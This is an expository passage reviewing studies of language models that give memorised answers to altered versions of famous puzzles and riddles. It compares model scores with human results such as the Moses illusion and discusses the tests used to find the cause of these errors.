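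Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, made two of these comparisons on school mathematics. They tested three small versions of DeepSeek-R1 on word problems in eleven languages and kept only the problems a model could answer without writing out any steps, where recall is most plausible. They then changed one number in each problem, which should change the answer, and separately reworded each problem without changing its numbers. A model that had memorised the problems should give the old answer to the version with the changed number and might fail the reworded one.

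When it wrote out its working, the largest model gave the old answer to 20% of the edited English problems and solved 99% of the reworded ones. Without working, the figures were 32% and 81%. The model had ten attempts at each problem, and one match was enough to count. A check also found that about 10% of the edits hadn't changed the correct answer. The team therefore treats its figures as an upper bound on memorisation and concludes that the models mostly recomputed their answers.

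That conclusion is reasonable, but the test has two gaps. The reworded problems kept their numbers, which might be enough for a model to recognise a problem it had memorised. For the edited problems, the score measures only whether the model repeated the old answer, not whether its new answer was right, so a model that replied with random numbers would appear to have reasoned. A context-shifted control would have exposed such a model.

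### Scores on 97 puzzles and their trivial versions

Malek and colleagues gave ten models 97 famous puzzles and trivialised versions of them. Four people marked the final answers by hand, usually one per answer, and decided ambiguous cases together. They counted a right answer as correct even if the working was wrong.

| Model | Originals right (%) | Variants right (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
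| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 40.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | 61.9 |

These scores are a better source for the gaps than the paper's text, which gives a range from 9.1 points for o3 to 54 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. That range doesn't match the paper's table, and the same sentence mistakenly says the models did better on the trivial versions.

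Every model did worse on the variants than on the originals, even though the variants were easier. Doing well on the originals didn't reliably predict doing well on the variants. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved six more originals than o3 but eleven fewer variants. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The gaps are probably wider than they would be for altered puzzles in general, because the collection keeps only variants that at least one model failed.

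### What the wrong answers contained

The markers also looked for context corruption, meaning material left over from the original puzzle. Malek and colleagues called a wrong solution "delirium" when it was almost identical to the original puzzle's solution.

The clearest example of delirium uses a puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Linda is a bright philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and the puzzle asks whether she is more probably a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second option, but two things together can't be more probable than one of them alone. The variant states that Linda is active in the feminist movement and asks whether she is more probably a bank teller or active in the movement, so the answer is given in the text. o1 replaced the new options with those of the classic version,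 explained the fallacy correctly and answered that she is more probably a bank teller.

The last column of the next table divides the wrong solutions containing such material by all of a model's wrong answers.

| Model | Solutions with material from the original, of 97 | Right anyway | Wrong, nearly the original solution | Wrong in another way | Share of all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
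| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80 | 7 | 40 | 33 | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 13 | 31 | 32 | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 | 12 | 26 | 25 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59 | 6 | 36 | 16 | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56 | 2 | 25 | 29 | 84% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41 | 4 | 14 | 23 | 74% |
| o1 | 38 | 6 | 22 | 10 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 4 | 20 | 10 | 83% |

(The three classes for Gemini 2.0 Flash add up to 58, not 59.) o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are missing because they often gave only a final answer, although their wrong answers usually matched the answer to the original puzzle. Models can also recall material from a different puzzle. o1 once answered a question about socks with the solution to another sock puzzle, and a marker who knew only the intended original could miss this.

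These counts are good evidence that the models were drawing on the originals, because most wrong answers contained steps that made no sense for the question asked. But a model that can't solve a problem may fall back on the nearest solution it knows, so the counts don't show that the models could have solved the variants.

### The same logic in a new setting

To test for that ability, Malek and colleagues made context-shifted controls for the 64 variants whose answer is a number or a category. o1 and a Gemini Flash model rewrote each variant in a new setting, and the researchers checked the results. About three quarters needed little or no editing. The chameleon variant became a question about 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different clubs meet, both switch to the third club, and the question is whether everyone can end up supporting the same club. They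 can all end up supporting Chelsea if each Spurs fan meets a different Arsenal fan.

| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Controls (%) | Controls minus variants (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 | 9 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 | 9 |
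| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 | 6 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 | 5 |

All nine models did better on the controls than on the variants. Malek and colleagues take this as further evidence that the wording and the models' memory of the originals caused much of the failure. The direction of the result supports them, but the size of the effect varies widely.

o1 scored 27 points lower on the variants than on the originals, and the controls recovered only nine of those points. It still got 41% of the controls wrong, although the answers were supposed to be obvious. Recall therefore explains part of o1's gap, and some of its failures look like inability. The other 18 points may also reflect help that o1 got from memory on the originals, since a remembered answer raises that score without any reasoning. Disguised originals would have measured this help, but the study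 has none.

o3 solved 47 of the 64 originals, 48 variants and 51 controls, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. On these puzzles, at least, resemblance to a famous text did little to reduce o3's accuracy.

Averages also don't show whether a model solved the controls for the variants it failed. o1 got 32 variants wrong and 38 controls right, so it could have solved the controls for as few as six of its failed variants or for all 32. A tester should therefore compare results puzzle by puzzle and report how often the model failed the variant but passed its control.

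Two selection choices widen the difference between variants and controls. The researchers kept variants that large models failed, and they kept a rewritten question only if the model that wrote it then answered it correctly, and otherwise asked for another. An incomplete disguise narrows the difference. A rule that turns fans of two clubs into fans of the third is still recognisably the rule about the chameleons. If a model recalled the old solution there, it would fail the control as well, and the comparison would understate recall.

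The fans question isn't an exact match for its variant either. 31, 31 and 49 all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the remainder argument from the original puzzle doesn't rule out any ending. With 15, 15 and 17 chameleons, it rules out two of the three. A model that followed the old method would therefore be less likely to go wrong on the fans question. Keeping 15, 15 and 17 would have avoided this.

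The scores for the 64 puzzles can't be combined with those for all 97. Gemini 2.5 Pro got six of the 97 originals wrong when people marked the answers, but about 18 of the 64 originals in the smaller set. This is probably because the team reworded some questions to ask for a number and used a program to mark the answers. A program may reject a right answer in an unexpected format, which would lower the scores for originals, variants and controls.

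### Disguising a puzzle that the model knows

In *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, Beyer and Reed (2025) disguised two famous puzzles without changing their logic. In the Einstein puzzle, five houses in a row each have a different colour, nationality, drink, cigar and pet. Fifteen clues, such as that the Norwegian lives next to the blue house, determine who has what. The Zebra puzzle works the same way. Both puzzles and their solutions are widely available online.

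Beyer and Reed turned each clue into a formula, replaced the things it mentioned, and turned the result back into English. One method replaced between one and five categories, for example turning the Norwegian into a fan of folk music and the blue house into a motorbike. Another method kept the categories and replaced everything in them, so the Norwegian became Dutch and milk became another drink. Each model filled in the whole grid, and its score was the share of cells it got right. Placing things at random in the correct rows would score 20% on average.

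On the original Einstein puzzle, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were nearly perfect. Their scores fell as more categories changed, and were close to 20% once all five had changed. Scores fell about as much when the categories stayed the same but every item in them was replaced. In a follow-up test that asked for the position of one item at a time, GPT-4o placed 23 of the 25 items correctly in every attempt on the original puzzle, and six of the 25 when the categories were the same but the items were new.

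Another version kept the people, colours and pets and only made the phrasing of the clues uniform. On the Zebra puzzle, most models did better with this phrasing than with the online text, so the uniform phrasing doesn't explain the losses. Beyer and Reed suggest that the passive sentences in the online text may have made it harder.

DeepSeek-R1 did better, scoring high on the Einstein puzzle until more than two categories had changed. But when part of the grid was disguised, it filled in the undisguised rows perfectly and made its mistakes in the disguised ones. A model solving the grid from the clues would be unlikely to produce this pattern, because a mistake in one row usually leads to mistakes in others. This suggests that R1 was filling in the familiar rows from memory.

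For GPT-4o, these results point to recall without the ability to solve the full puzzle. If GPT-4o gave the old solution to an Einstein puzzle with an altered clue, it would be wrong to conclude that familiarity had overridden a skill, because the disguised versions show that it lacked the skill. The open models also did about as badly on the disguised puzzles as on newly generated ones of the same size. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, got 34% of the cells right in new five-by-five grids. But all the models in the follow-up test completed the first two steps of the solution in every version, which for the Einstein puzzle means placing the Norwegian, the milk and the blue house. Inability is therefore a less likely explanation when an altered variant needs only one or two steps.

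The study has only three disguised versions for each method and puzzle, and R1's results were unstable. Its fairly good average on the Einstein puzzle with new items in the original categories came from one high score and two low ones. Beyer and Reed note that they left the phrases about position unchanged, so some of the original text survived. The automatic replacement also seems to have produced at least one odd word. When "blue" became "motorbike", the cigar brand Bluemaster became "motorbikemaster" in a list of jobs. This doesn't change the logic, but anyone who uses a program to disguise a puzzle should read the result before giving it to a model.

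### Removing a fact that the answer depends on

If a puzzle no longer contains enough information to reach the published answer, a model that still gives that answer must have got it from somewhere else. For example, one could delete both mentions of the number 100 from the locker puzzle. The number of open lockers then depends on the missing total, so a model that still answers 10 has filled in that total itself.

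Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, applied the idea to 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. The puzzles give an average of 16 sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and ask the solver to translate new ones. They made two damaged versions of each puzzle, deleting a random example sentence from one and an example chosen for its importance from the other.

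They measured each example's importance by counting the questions that need a word found only in that example. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains *hoti*, meaning "is", and two questions need it. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example was essential in this sense. In the other seven, every word the questions needed appeared in more than one example.

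This count is only an approximation, as Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge. In a language that builds long words from reusable parts, a solver may be able to reconstruct a missing word. A solver can also use context. One of the two Pali questions gives a sentence whose other words mean "king", "the village's" and "god", and a sensible solver would guess that the missing word is "is". The other question asks for a Pali translation of "The meaning of the world is god". Nobody could produce *hoti*, the Pali word for "is", without having met it before, so questions of this kind make the better test.

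In March 2026, the researchers gave the original and damaged puzzles to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The prompt told the models to use only the information provided and to write "N/A" if it was insufficient. Across the 106 damaged puzzles, GPT-5.4 never wrote "N/A" for one that it had answered in its original form, while Gemini did so twice and Claude 21 times. Ten of Claude's abstentions were on puzzles with random deletions and eleven on puzzles with targeted deletions, so they didn't depend on the type of deletion.

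Average scores fell only slightly after the targeted deletions. With abstentions counted as zero, Gemini's fell from 0.73 to 0.66, GPT-5.4's from 0.43 to 0.41 and Claude's from 0.31 to 0.29. The human average on the same puzzles was 0.48. Small drops are expected because deleting an example affects only a few of a puzzle's questions.

Majmudar and Filatova therefore looked at individual puzzles. They gave Gemini the original puzzle and its answers, and asked it to judge whether the answers could still be worked out from each damaged version. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as high on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original, and on seven of these it scored higher. Its score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 0.70 to 0.90 after the targeted deletion, and its score on a Karelian puzzle rose from 0.31 to 0.54 after a random one.

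These cases are weaker evidence of recall than they first appear. Recall alone would leave a score unchanged rather than raise it, and each model attempted each version only once, so at least some of the rises are probably due to chance. The 14 ties are also ambiguous. Majmudar and Filatova take them to mean that Gemini gave identical answers with and without the missing example, but two different sets of answers can earn the same score. A model that had failed the affected questions before they were damaged could also tie, because its score on them could not fall. A more direct measure would count only the damaged questions and check whether the model produced the deleted word.

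A model that wrote *hoti* might have learned the word from a Pali grammar rather than from the Olympiad's published answers. Majmudar and Filatova say their test doesn't separate memorised answers from knowledge of the language or from inference. They suggest follow-up tests with reworded puzzles and with new puzzles in extinct languages, whose answers no model could have seen.

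## Testing people on the same questions

A context-shifted control can show that a model is able to do the reasoning an altered variant needs, but not how people would do on that variant. People also answer the question they expected instead of the one they were asked, which psychologists have studied since the 1940s. Showing that carry-over errors are a weakness of language models in particular therefore requires testing people on the same questions. The results also help to check the questions, because a model's failure is weak evidence about the model if most people miss the edit or read it differently from the answer key.

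### Luchins's water jars

Luchins's experiments on the Einstellung effect asked people to imagine three jars of different sizes and work out how to measure a given amount of water. In an example from Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour from it once into the 21-unit jar and twice into the 3-unit jar, which leaves 100 units (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After several problems that needed this method, Luchins gave people problems with a much shorter solution.

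The problems below come from *Mind the Trap*, a later study of mental rigidity that adapted Luchins's task.

| Jars A, B, C | Goal | Long method (B − A − 2C) | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | None |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C = 20 |
| 14, 39, 8 | 6 | 9 (wrong) | A − C = 6 |

With jars of 23, 49 and 3, the long method gives the right answer but takes unnecessary steps. With jars of 14, 39 and 8, it leaves 9 units instead of the required 6. The second problem is the closest to an altered variant, because the practised method now gives a wrong answer. People who had practised the long method often kept using it even on such problems.

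According to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), more than half of Luchins's participants found the short solution once he had told them "Don't be blind." Language models may make similar mistakes for different reasons, though. Luchins's participants picked up their habit in a few minutes, from a handful of problems that could all be solved the same way, while a model learns a famous puzzle from thousands of pages of text.

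### The Moses illusion

The Moses illusion, in which a single name is changed, is a better match for an altered famous question. In 1981 the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people say two, but in the Bible Noah took the animals. Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be faulty. Although participants knew the relevant facts, they still gave the answer to the unaltered question 52.3% of the time across four questions of this kind.

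The error rate depended heavily on the edit. When the sentence began with Moses and people only had to judge it true or false, it fell to 26.5%. Names closer in meaning to Noah fooled more people, and with "Nixon" the illusion disappeared. Two collections of altered questions could therefore give quite different error rates for the same people or the same model, depending partly on how well the writers hid the edits.

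One explanation is that people notice the wrong name but politely answer as if the questioner had said Noah, much as a model might treat an odd detail as the user's slip. The psychologists Reder and Kusbit tested this by telling some people to answer literally and others to ignore small mistakes. If people were noticing the name and overlooking it, answering literally should have been easier, because it takes one less step. People did better when told to ignore mistakes, which suggests that many of them never noticed that the name was wrong. The rival explanation is that people match only part of a question against memory, and that animals, an ark and a biblical name are a close enough match.

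Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested the politeness explanation in another way. They gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them with a wrong detail. Every question had a "can't say" option, and the instructions explained when to choose it. On average, the students still chose the expected answer for 9.7 of the 20 altered questions and "can't say" for 7.9. Some may not have known the facts, since other students at the same university answered plain questions about these details correctly 69.7% of the time. But even if the students gave the expected answer every time they didn't know the fact, they would still have missed roughly a quarter of the mistakes they knew enough to catch. In later experiments, Speckmann and Unkelbach paid people for right answers, and the illusion shrank only a little. Carelessness and the lack of a suitable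 option therefore explain little of it.

### Early models on false-premise questions

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, put 50 new questions of the Moses type to a series of OpenAI models. One question was which famous artist designed the Sagrada Familia, "located in Madrid". The church is in Barcelona. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí" without pointing out the error, the researchers started a new conversation and asked where the church is. They counted the model as fooled only if it then gave the correct city.

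The GPT-3 model text-davinci-003 was fooled 72% of the time and caught the mistake 18% of the time. ChatGPT caught 74% of the mistakes with GPT-3.5 and 88% with GPT-4. About 455 people each answered one of these questions, and 26% caught the mistake while 64% missed it. The researchers describe asking only the models the follow-up question, so the 64% probably includes some people who didn't know where the church is.

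Adding "Think carefully and check the question for invalid assumptions" to the prompt raised text-davinci-003's score from 18% to 54%. Luchins's warning had a similar effect on people.

These models are all years out of date now, but by 2023 the best of them already caught false premises far more often than people did. That skill doesn't guarantee success on altered riddles. A model has reason to object to the Madrid question because the text conflicts with what it knows. An altered riddle contains nothing false, and the answer the model has learned is wrong for the new version.

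### Thirty riddles with the trick removed

The fullest comparison of people and models on altered questions is *The Riddle Riddle*, which four researchers at Princeton University released in June 2026. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, but one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg in it. In the variant, only five people take an egg, so one is left over. In another original, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the variant, they catch four fish and have one each, because they are four people.

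The nine models answered each question ten times, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. The 100 people came to a quiet room on campus and received course credit or $10. Each person wrote answers and brief explanations for three originals and three variants, in random order and with no time limit. About ten people answered each question.

The table gives the percentage of right answers under the permissive answer key, which accepts any logically sound answer. The last column shows how many of the 30 originals each model could continue almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

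| | Originals right (%) | Variants right (%) | Originals recited, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 73.5 | 50.7 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 13 |
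| All nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 | |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | |

(The researchers also give estimates that allow for some riddles being harder than others. These differ by a few points, for example 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the variants and 30% for Claude Opus 4.6.)

Every model did worse on the variants than on the originals, while people did much better on the variants. Averaged over both kinds of question, the models scored 67.9% and people 65.8%, so the overall scores alone would make them look about equal.

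Unlike the other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only ten points, and it was the only one that scored above the people on the variants. With 30 riddles, its lead of five or six points over the people is too small to mean much, but its lead of almost 30 points over the next model is large enough to be meaningful.

### What the two marking schemes show

The strict key, which accepts only one answer per question, lowers people's score on the variants only slightly, to 77.4%.

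For three of the variants, the permissive key also accepts the answer to the original. For example, a cowboy who rides in on Sunday and out on Monday could be riding a horse called Sunday. This answer fits the text, so it isn't a carry-over error, but a model may well have given it from memory. The permissive scores therefore count as correct some cases in which a model gave the original's trick answer to a question that didn't need one.

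The judge also labeled each answer "inventive" if it relied on wordplay, a double meaning or some other trick, and "literal" if it took the question at face value. People gave inventive answers to 63.3% of the originals and 11.6% of the variants, while the models did so for 82.7% and 49.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from an estimated 98% to 3%, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 98% to 78%.

Of the models' wrong answers to the variants, 90.8% were inventive, meaning that they relied on an invented trick. The researchers compare this with people's wrong answers to the originals, 57.6% of which were literal, but these percentages describe opposite mistakes on different questions. It is more direct to compare answers to the variants alone. The models got 49.3% of the variants wrong, so about 45% of all their answers to the variants were both wrong and inventive. For people, that figure is at most 11.6%, because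 11.6% of all their answers to the variants were inventive.

Some of that 45% may not be carry-over errors, because the judge didn't record whether an invented trick was the one from the original. A model that expects every riddle to have a trick might make up a new one. The two strategies are also sometimes hard to tell apart. For instance, the key lists "a kitten" as a literal answer to a riddle about something that looks and acts like a cat but isn't one.

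### The memorisation check

The researchers used the completion test to check whether remembering a riddle helped models with the original and hurt them on the variant. They first compared whole models and found that those that recited more riddles also got more originals right, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean identical rankings). This is weak evidence that the models answered from memory, because more capable models tend to memorise more text and also to solve more riddles.

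The second, better analysis used each model's similarity score for each riddle, which measures how closely the model's continuation matched the real text, and allowed for differences between models and between riddles. It produced two odds ratios. Each is the number by which the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) are multiplied when the similarity score rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between scores.

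The odds ratio was 1.43 for the originals (margin of error 1.10 to 1.84), which would raise a model's chance of solving one from 85% to 89%. For the variants it was 0.76 (0.64 to 0.90), which would lower a 50% chance to 43%.

A difference in general ability couldn't easily explain these opposite effects, since a more capable model should do better on both versions. They are good evidence that memorizing the originals contributed to the models' errors. But the effect on the variants is only about seven points, compared with an average gap of 34 points between originals and variants. The effect may be small partly because the test measures memorization of the wording, and a model can learn a riddle's answer without being able to recite its text.

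A model can make the error without remembering a riddle's wording, and remembering the wording doesn't always lead to the error. Qwen3.5 recited almost nothing but got half of the variants wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recited equally many riddles but ranked at opposite ends of the table.

### How fair the comparison was

The researchers dropped eight answers from people who had seen the riddle before, but kept every answer from the models, even though the models could recite many of the riddles. Putting those eight answers back would change little, because people would still have scored about 78% even if all eight had been wrong answers to variants.

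The more serious problem is that most participants probably didn't know the riddles, since they solved only half of the originals. Someone who has never heard that the cowboy's horse is called Sunday can't carry that answer over to the variant. The study therefore shows that people read the variants correctly when they mostly don't know the originals, while models that often know the originals misread the variants. It doesn't show how people would do if they knew the originals as well as the models did. The Moses illusion suggests that they would do worse, because people in those experiments knew the facts and still missed the change about half of the time. A researcher could test this by teaching people the 30 riddles with their answers and giving them the variants a week later.

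People and models also answered under different conditions. People could take as long as they liked. The researchers report that no model used a thinking mode, and they switched it off for Qwen3.5 because its replies kept timing out. Because the prompt asked for a single answer and one sentence of explanation, most of the models could do almost no written reasoning before answering.

For the two Gemini Pro models, however, that report is probably mistaken. The researchers left the models on their default settings, and according to Google's *Gemini thinking* page for developers, thinking can't be turned off in Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, the thinking level in Gemini 3.1 Pro is "high" by default and can't be set below "low". The best result in the study therefore probably came from a model that was thinking before it answered. Thinking can't be the whole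 explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was presumably thinking too and solved only 47% of the variants.

Models got each question in a new conversation, so they had only its riddle-like wording to go on, while people answered six questions in one sitting. Those six usually included both kinds, so people might have realised after one or two that some had plain answers. A tester can remove this difference by giving each model the same sets of six, one set per conversation.

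The researchers concede that a model could reasonably expect a trick from the form of the question, since nearly all riddles online have one. But they argue that the model still fails to check whether this particular question needs one. The human results give this argument some support, because people who saw the same wording, including the closing "How is this possible?", invented a trick for only about one variant in nine.

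## Finding the cause of an error

A model that pulls the lever to save five dead people may have recalled the classic trolley problem or treated "dead" as a typo. The right fix depends on the cause, since a note that the wording is deliberate could help if the model assumed a typo but probably not if it recalled the classic problem. The table lists five possible causes, the behavior to expect from each, and a test that helps distinguish it from the others.

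| Cause | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalls a stored answer | The wrong answer is the original's, and the error mostly disappears in an unfamiliar setting | Use a context-shifted control |
| The model favours common answers and tasks over rare ones | Errors drift towards common text, even where no original has that answer | Keep the question and change how common the right answer is |
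| The model takes the edit for a slip | The working mentions a typo, and the error disappears once the prompt rules one out | Say that the wording is deliberate |
| The model registers the edit and overrides it from habit | The model restates the edit correctly, then reasons as if it weren't there | Read the working for the point where the edit drops out |
| The model is unreliable on any question of this kind | Accuracy swings with details that don't matter, in the control as well | Change irrelevant numbers |

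Before trying to separate the possible causes, a tester should check whether the model took in the edit by asking it to restate the premises. It's best to do this in a separate conversation, because asking before the question draws attention to the edit and may remove the error. For example, an edited puzzle may say that five people are already dead. If the model restates this correctly but talks of saving five lives when it has to decide, it can read the edit and goes wrong later. If it describes the five as living, it lost the detail in reading.

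### Recalling a stored answer

Researchers use "memorisation" in at least three senses, not all of which identify the cause of an error. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, defines it as reproducing previously seen text almost exactly, which usually works only if the wording changes little. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a model that solves familiar problems but fails on modified versions. Under that definition, nearly every carry-over error is memorisation, so the word describes the error without explaining it.

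They mention a third definition, under which a model has memorised an answer if it would have answered differently without similar examples in its training data. This is the closest of the three to recall as the cause of an answer, but it is the hardest to check, because nobody outside the company that made a commercial model can retrain it without the trolley problem. The evidence for recall is therefore mostly indirect, such as Malek and colleagues' context-shifted controls and the completion test in *The Riddle Riddle*.

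### Favouring common text over rare text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed a more general explanation in *Embers of Autoregression*. Because language models are trained mostly to predict the next word, they expected models to do better when a task and its right answer are common in internet text, even for tasks with a fixed procedure, where frequency should make no difference. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks, including reversing a list of words and counting letters.

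One task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and it appears in internet text about 60 times as often as a shift of two. Both models did much better with 13, although decoding either shift takes the same steps. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

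GPT-4 was also more accurate when the right answer was a more probable piece of text. With the common shift of 13, it decoded 51% of the messages that were ordinary sentences, but only 13% of those that were unlikely strings of words. When a sequence contained 29 letters, GPT-4 counted 30, a much more common number in text.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which says that

P(answer | question) is proportional to P(question | answer) × P(answer).

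The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the question, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. If only one answer fits, the first factor should be zero for every other candidate, and how common an answer is shouldn't matter. But a trained model estimates the fit imperfectly, so some wrong answers still have a small chance, and the model can choose one that is very common. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave as if it did this calculation, not that it does it.

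Giving the famous answer to an altered puzzle can be seen as an extreme form of the same tendency, since that answer is very common in text and nearly fits. But the general tendency should also cause errors that recalling an original can't explain, and the locker puzzle could be used to look for them. If only two people walk past the lockers, 50 out of 100 stay open, or 47 out of 94. With 94 lockers, a model that recalls the original solution would count the square numbers up to 94 and answer 9. A model that leans towards common numbers would be right more often when the answer is 50 than when it is 47, and its mistakes would probably be close to the right answer.

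A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1. The model did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones until the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", it sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. Rare answers still had a large effect. On shift ciphers, the model's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. o1 is two years old, so the effects may be much smaller in current models. The claim was also only that rare answers are harder for a language model, not impossible.

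### Taking the edit for a slip

Sometimes it is sensible to assume that the user made a mistake, and Bayes' rule shows when. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 100,000 people want to ask a model about the trolley problem. Of these, 1% (1,000 people) really mean that the five on the track are dead, and say so. The other 99,000 mean the original, but 0.1% of them (99 people) type exactly the edited wording by mistake. The model then receives 1,099 messages with the edit, and the probability that the sender meant it is

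(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.01 / 0.01099 ≈ 0.91.

So the edit is deliberate about 91% of the time, even though 99% of people who ask about the trolley problem mean the original. A model that assumes the original because almost everyone means it fails to account for how rarely people mistype the problem in just this way.

A slip is generally the better guess when more people would type the wording by accident than on purpose. For example, if only 0.01% of 100,000 askers meant the edit, there would be 10 deliberate messages and about 100 mistaken ones, so only about 9% of the messages with that wording would be deliberate.

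Some altered variants are fairer than others because the change is harder to mistake for a slip. Changing 13 chameleons to 15 takes one wrong digit, so a model could reasonably suspect a typo, but nobody writes by accident that the parents in the transfusion case have already consented. A slip is also likely when hardly anyone would want to ask the question as written, such as one that asks for the price of apples to be worked out from the price of pears. Altered puzzles are often so easy that an ordinary user would have no reason to ask them, which is some evidence of a slip, but people who test chatbots often ask such questions.

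Even when the user has probably misquoted the original, a model rarely has to choose between the two versions. It can answer the question as written and add a sentence about the classic version, or ask which one the user meant. Answering the classic version without saying so is hard to defend, unless the prompt demands only a final answer, as many tests do. A fair test should let the model add a comment.

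The obvious test is to tell the model that the wording is deliberate. Jang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, using altered mathematics problems. They inserted a note into the model's reply stating that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model must follow the instructions. They tried three versions of the note.

| Problems | Without a note | With each of the three notes | Unaltered problems, without a note |
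|---|---|---|---|
| AIME competition | 30% right | 43%, 38%, 36% | 73% |
| Second mathematics test | 31% right | 41%, 37%, 32% | 86% |

The best note closed less than a third of the gap between the altered and unaltered problems in the first row and less than a fifth in the second. The margins of error are six to eight points, so the weaker notes may have had no effect. So suspected typos can explain only a small part of these errors, although the gap may also reflect differences in difficulty between the two sets of problems.

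A larger gain would not have proved that the model suspected a typo either, since any reminder to follow the instructions might make it read more carefully. A third condition with a note that doesn't mention typos, such as "Read the question carefully", would help separate the two effects.

### Registering the edit and overriding it

Jang and colleagues argue that models often recognize an unusual condition but then ignore it and use a familiar method. They call this "reasoning rigidity". One of their examples alters the puzzle behind the Fibonacci numbers, in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the population keeps growing. In the variant, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A model without a thinking mode answered correctly, but a reasoning model rejected the literal reading as trivial, changed the condition to "temporarily infertile" and calculated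 the usual sequence. In another example, the prompt stated that the question was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (the puzzle about moving discs between three pegs), but the model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

Jang and colleagues sort such failures into three patterns. In "interpretation overload", a model drifts between several readings of the question instead of accepting the plain one. In "input distrust", it treats the question as containing a typo, mistranslation or other input error. In "partial instruction attention", it uses only some of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent ones. The rabbit example shows that these patterns can overlap with a guess about the user's intentions, because a model that rejects a reading as too trivial is in effect inferring that nobody would ask such an easy question.

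The paper's best evidence for overriding comes from a test with 80 altered puzzles. Each model attempted every puzzle 16 times, and another model judged whether the working reflected the changed condition.

| Model | Thinking mode | Registered the condition | Right, of those runs | Right, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 84% | 74% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 96% | 38% | 37% |
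| Qwen3-235B | Off | 86% | 74% | 65% |
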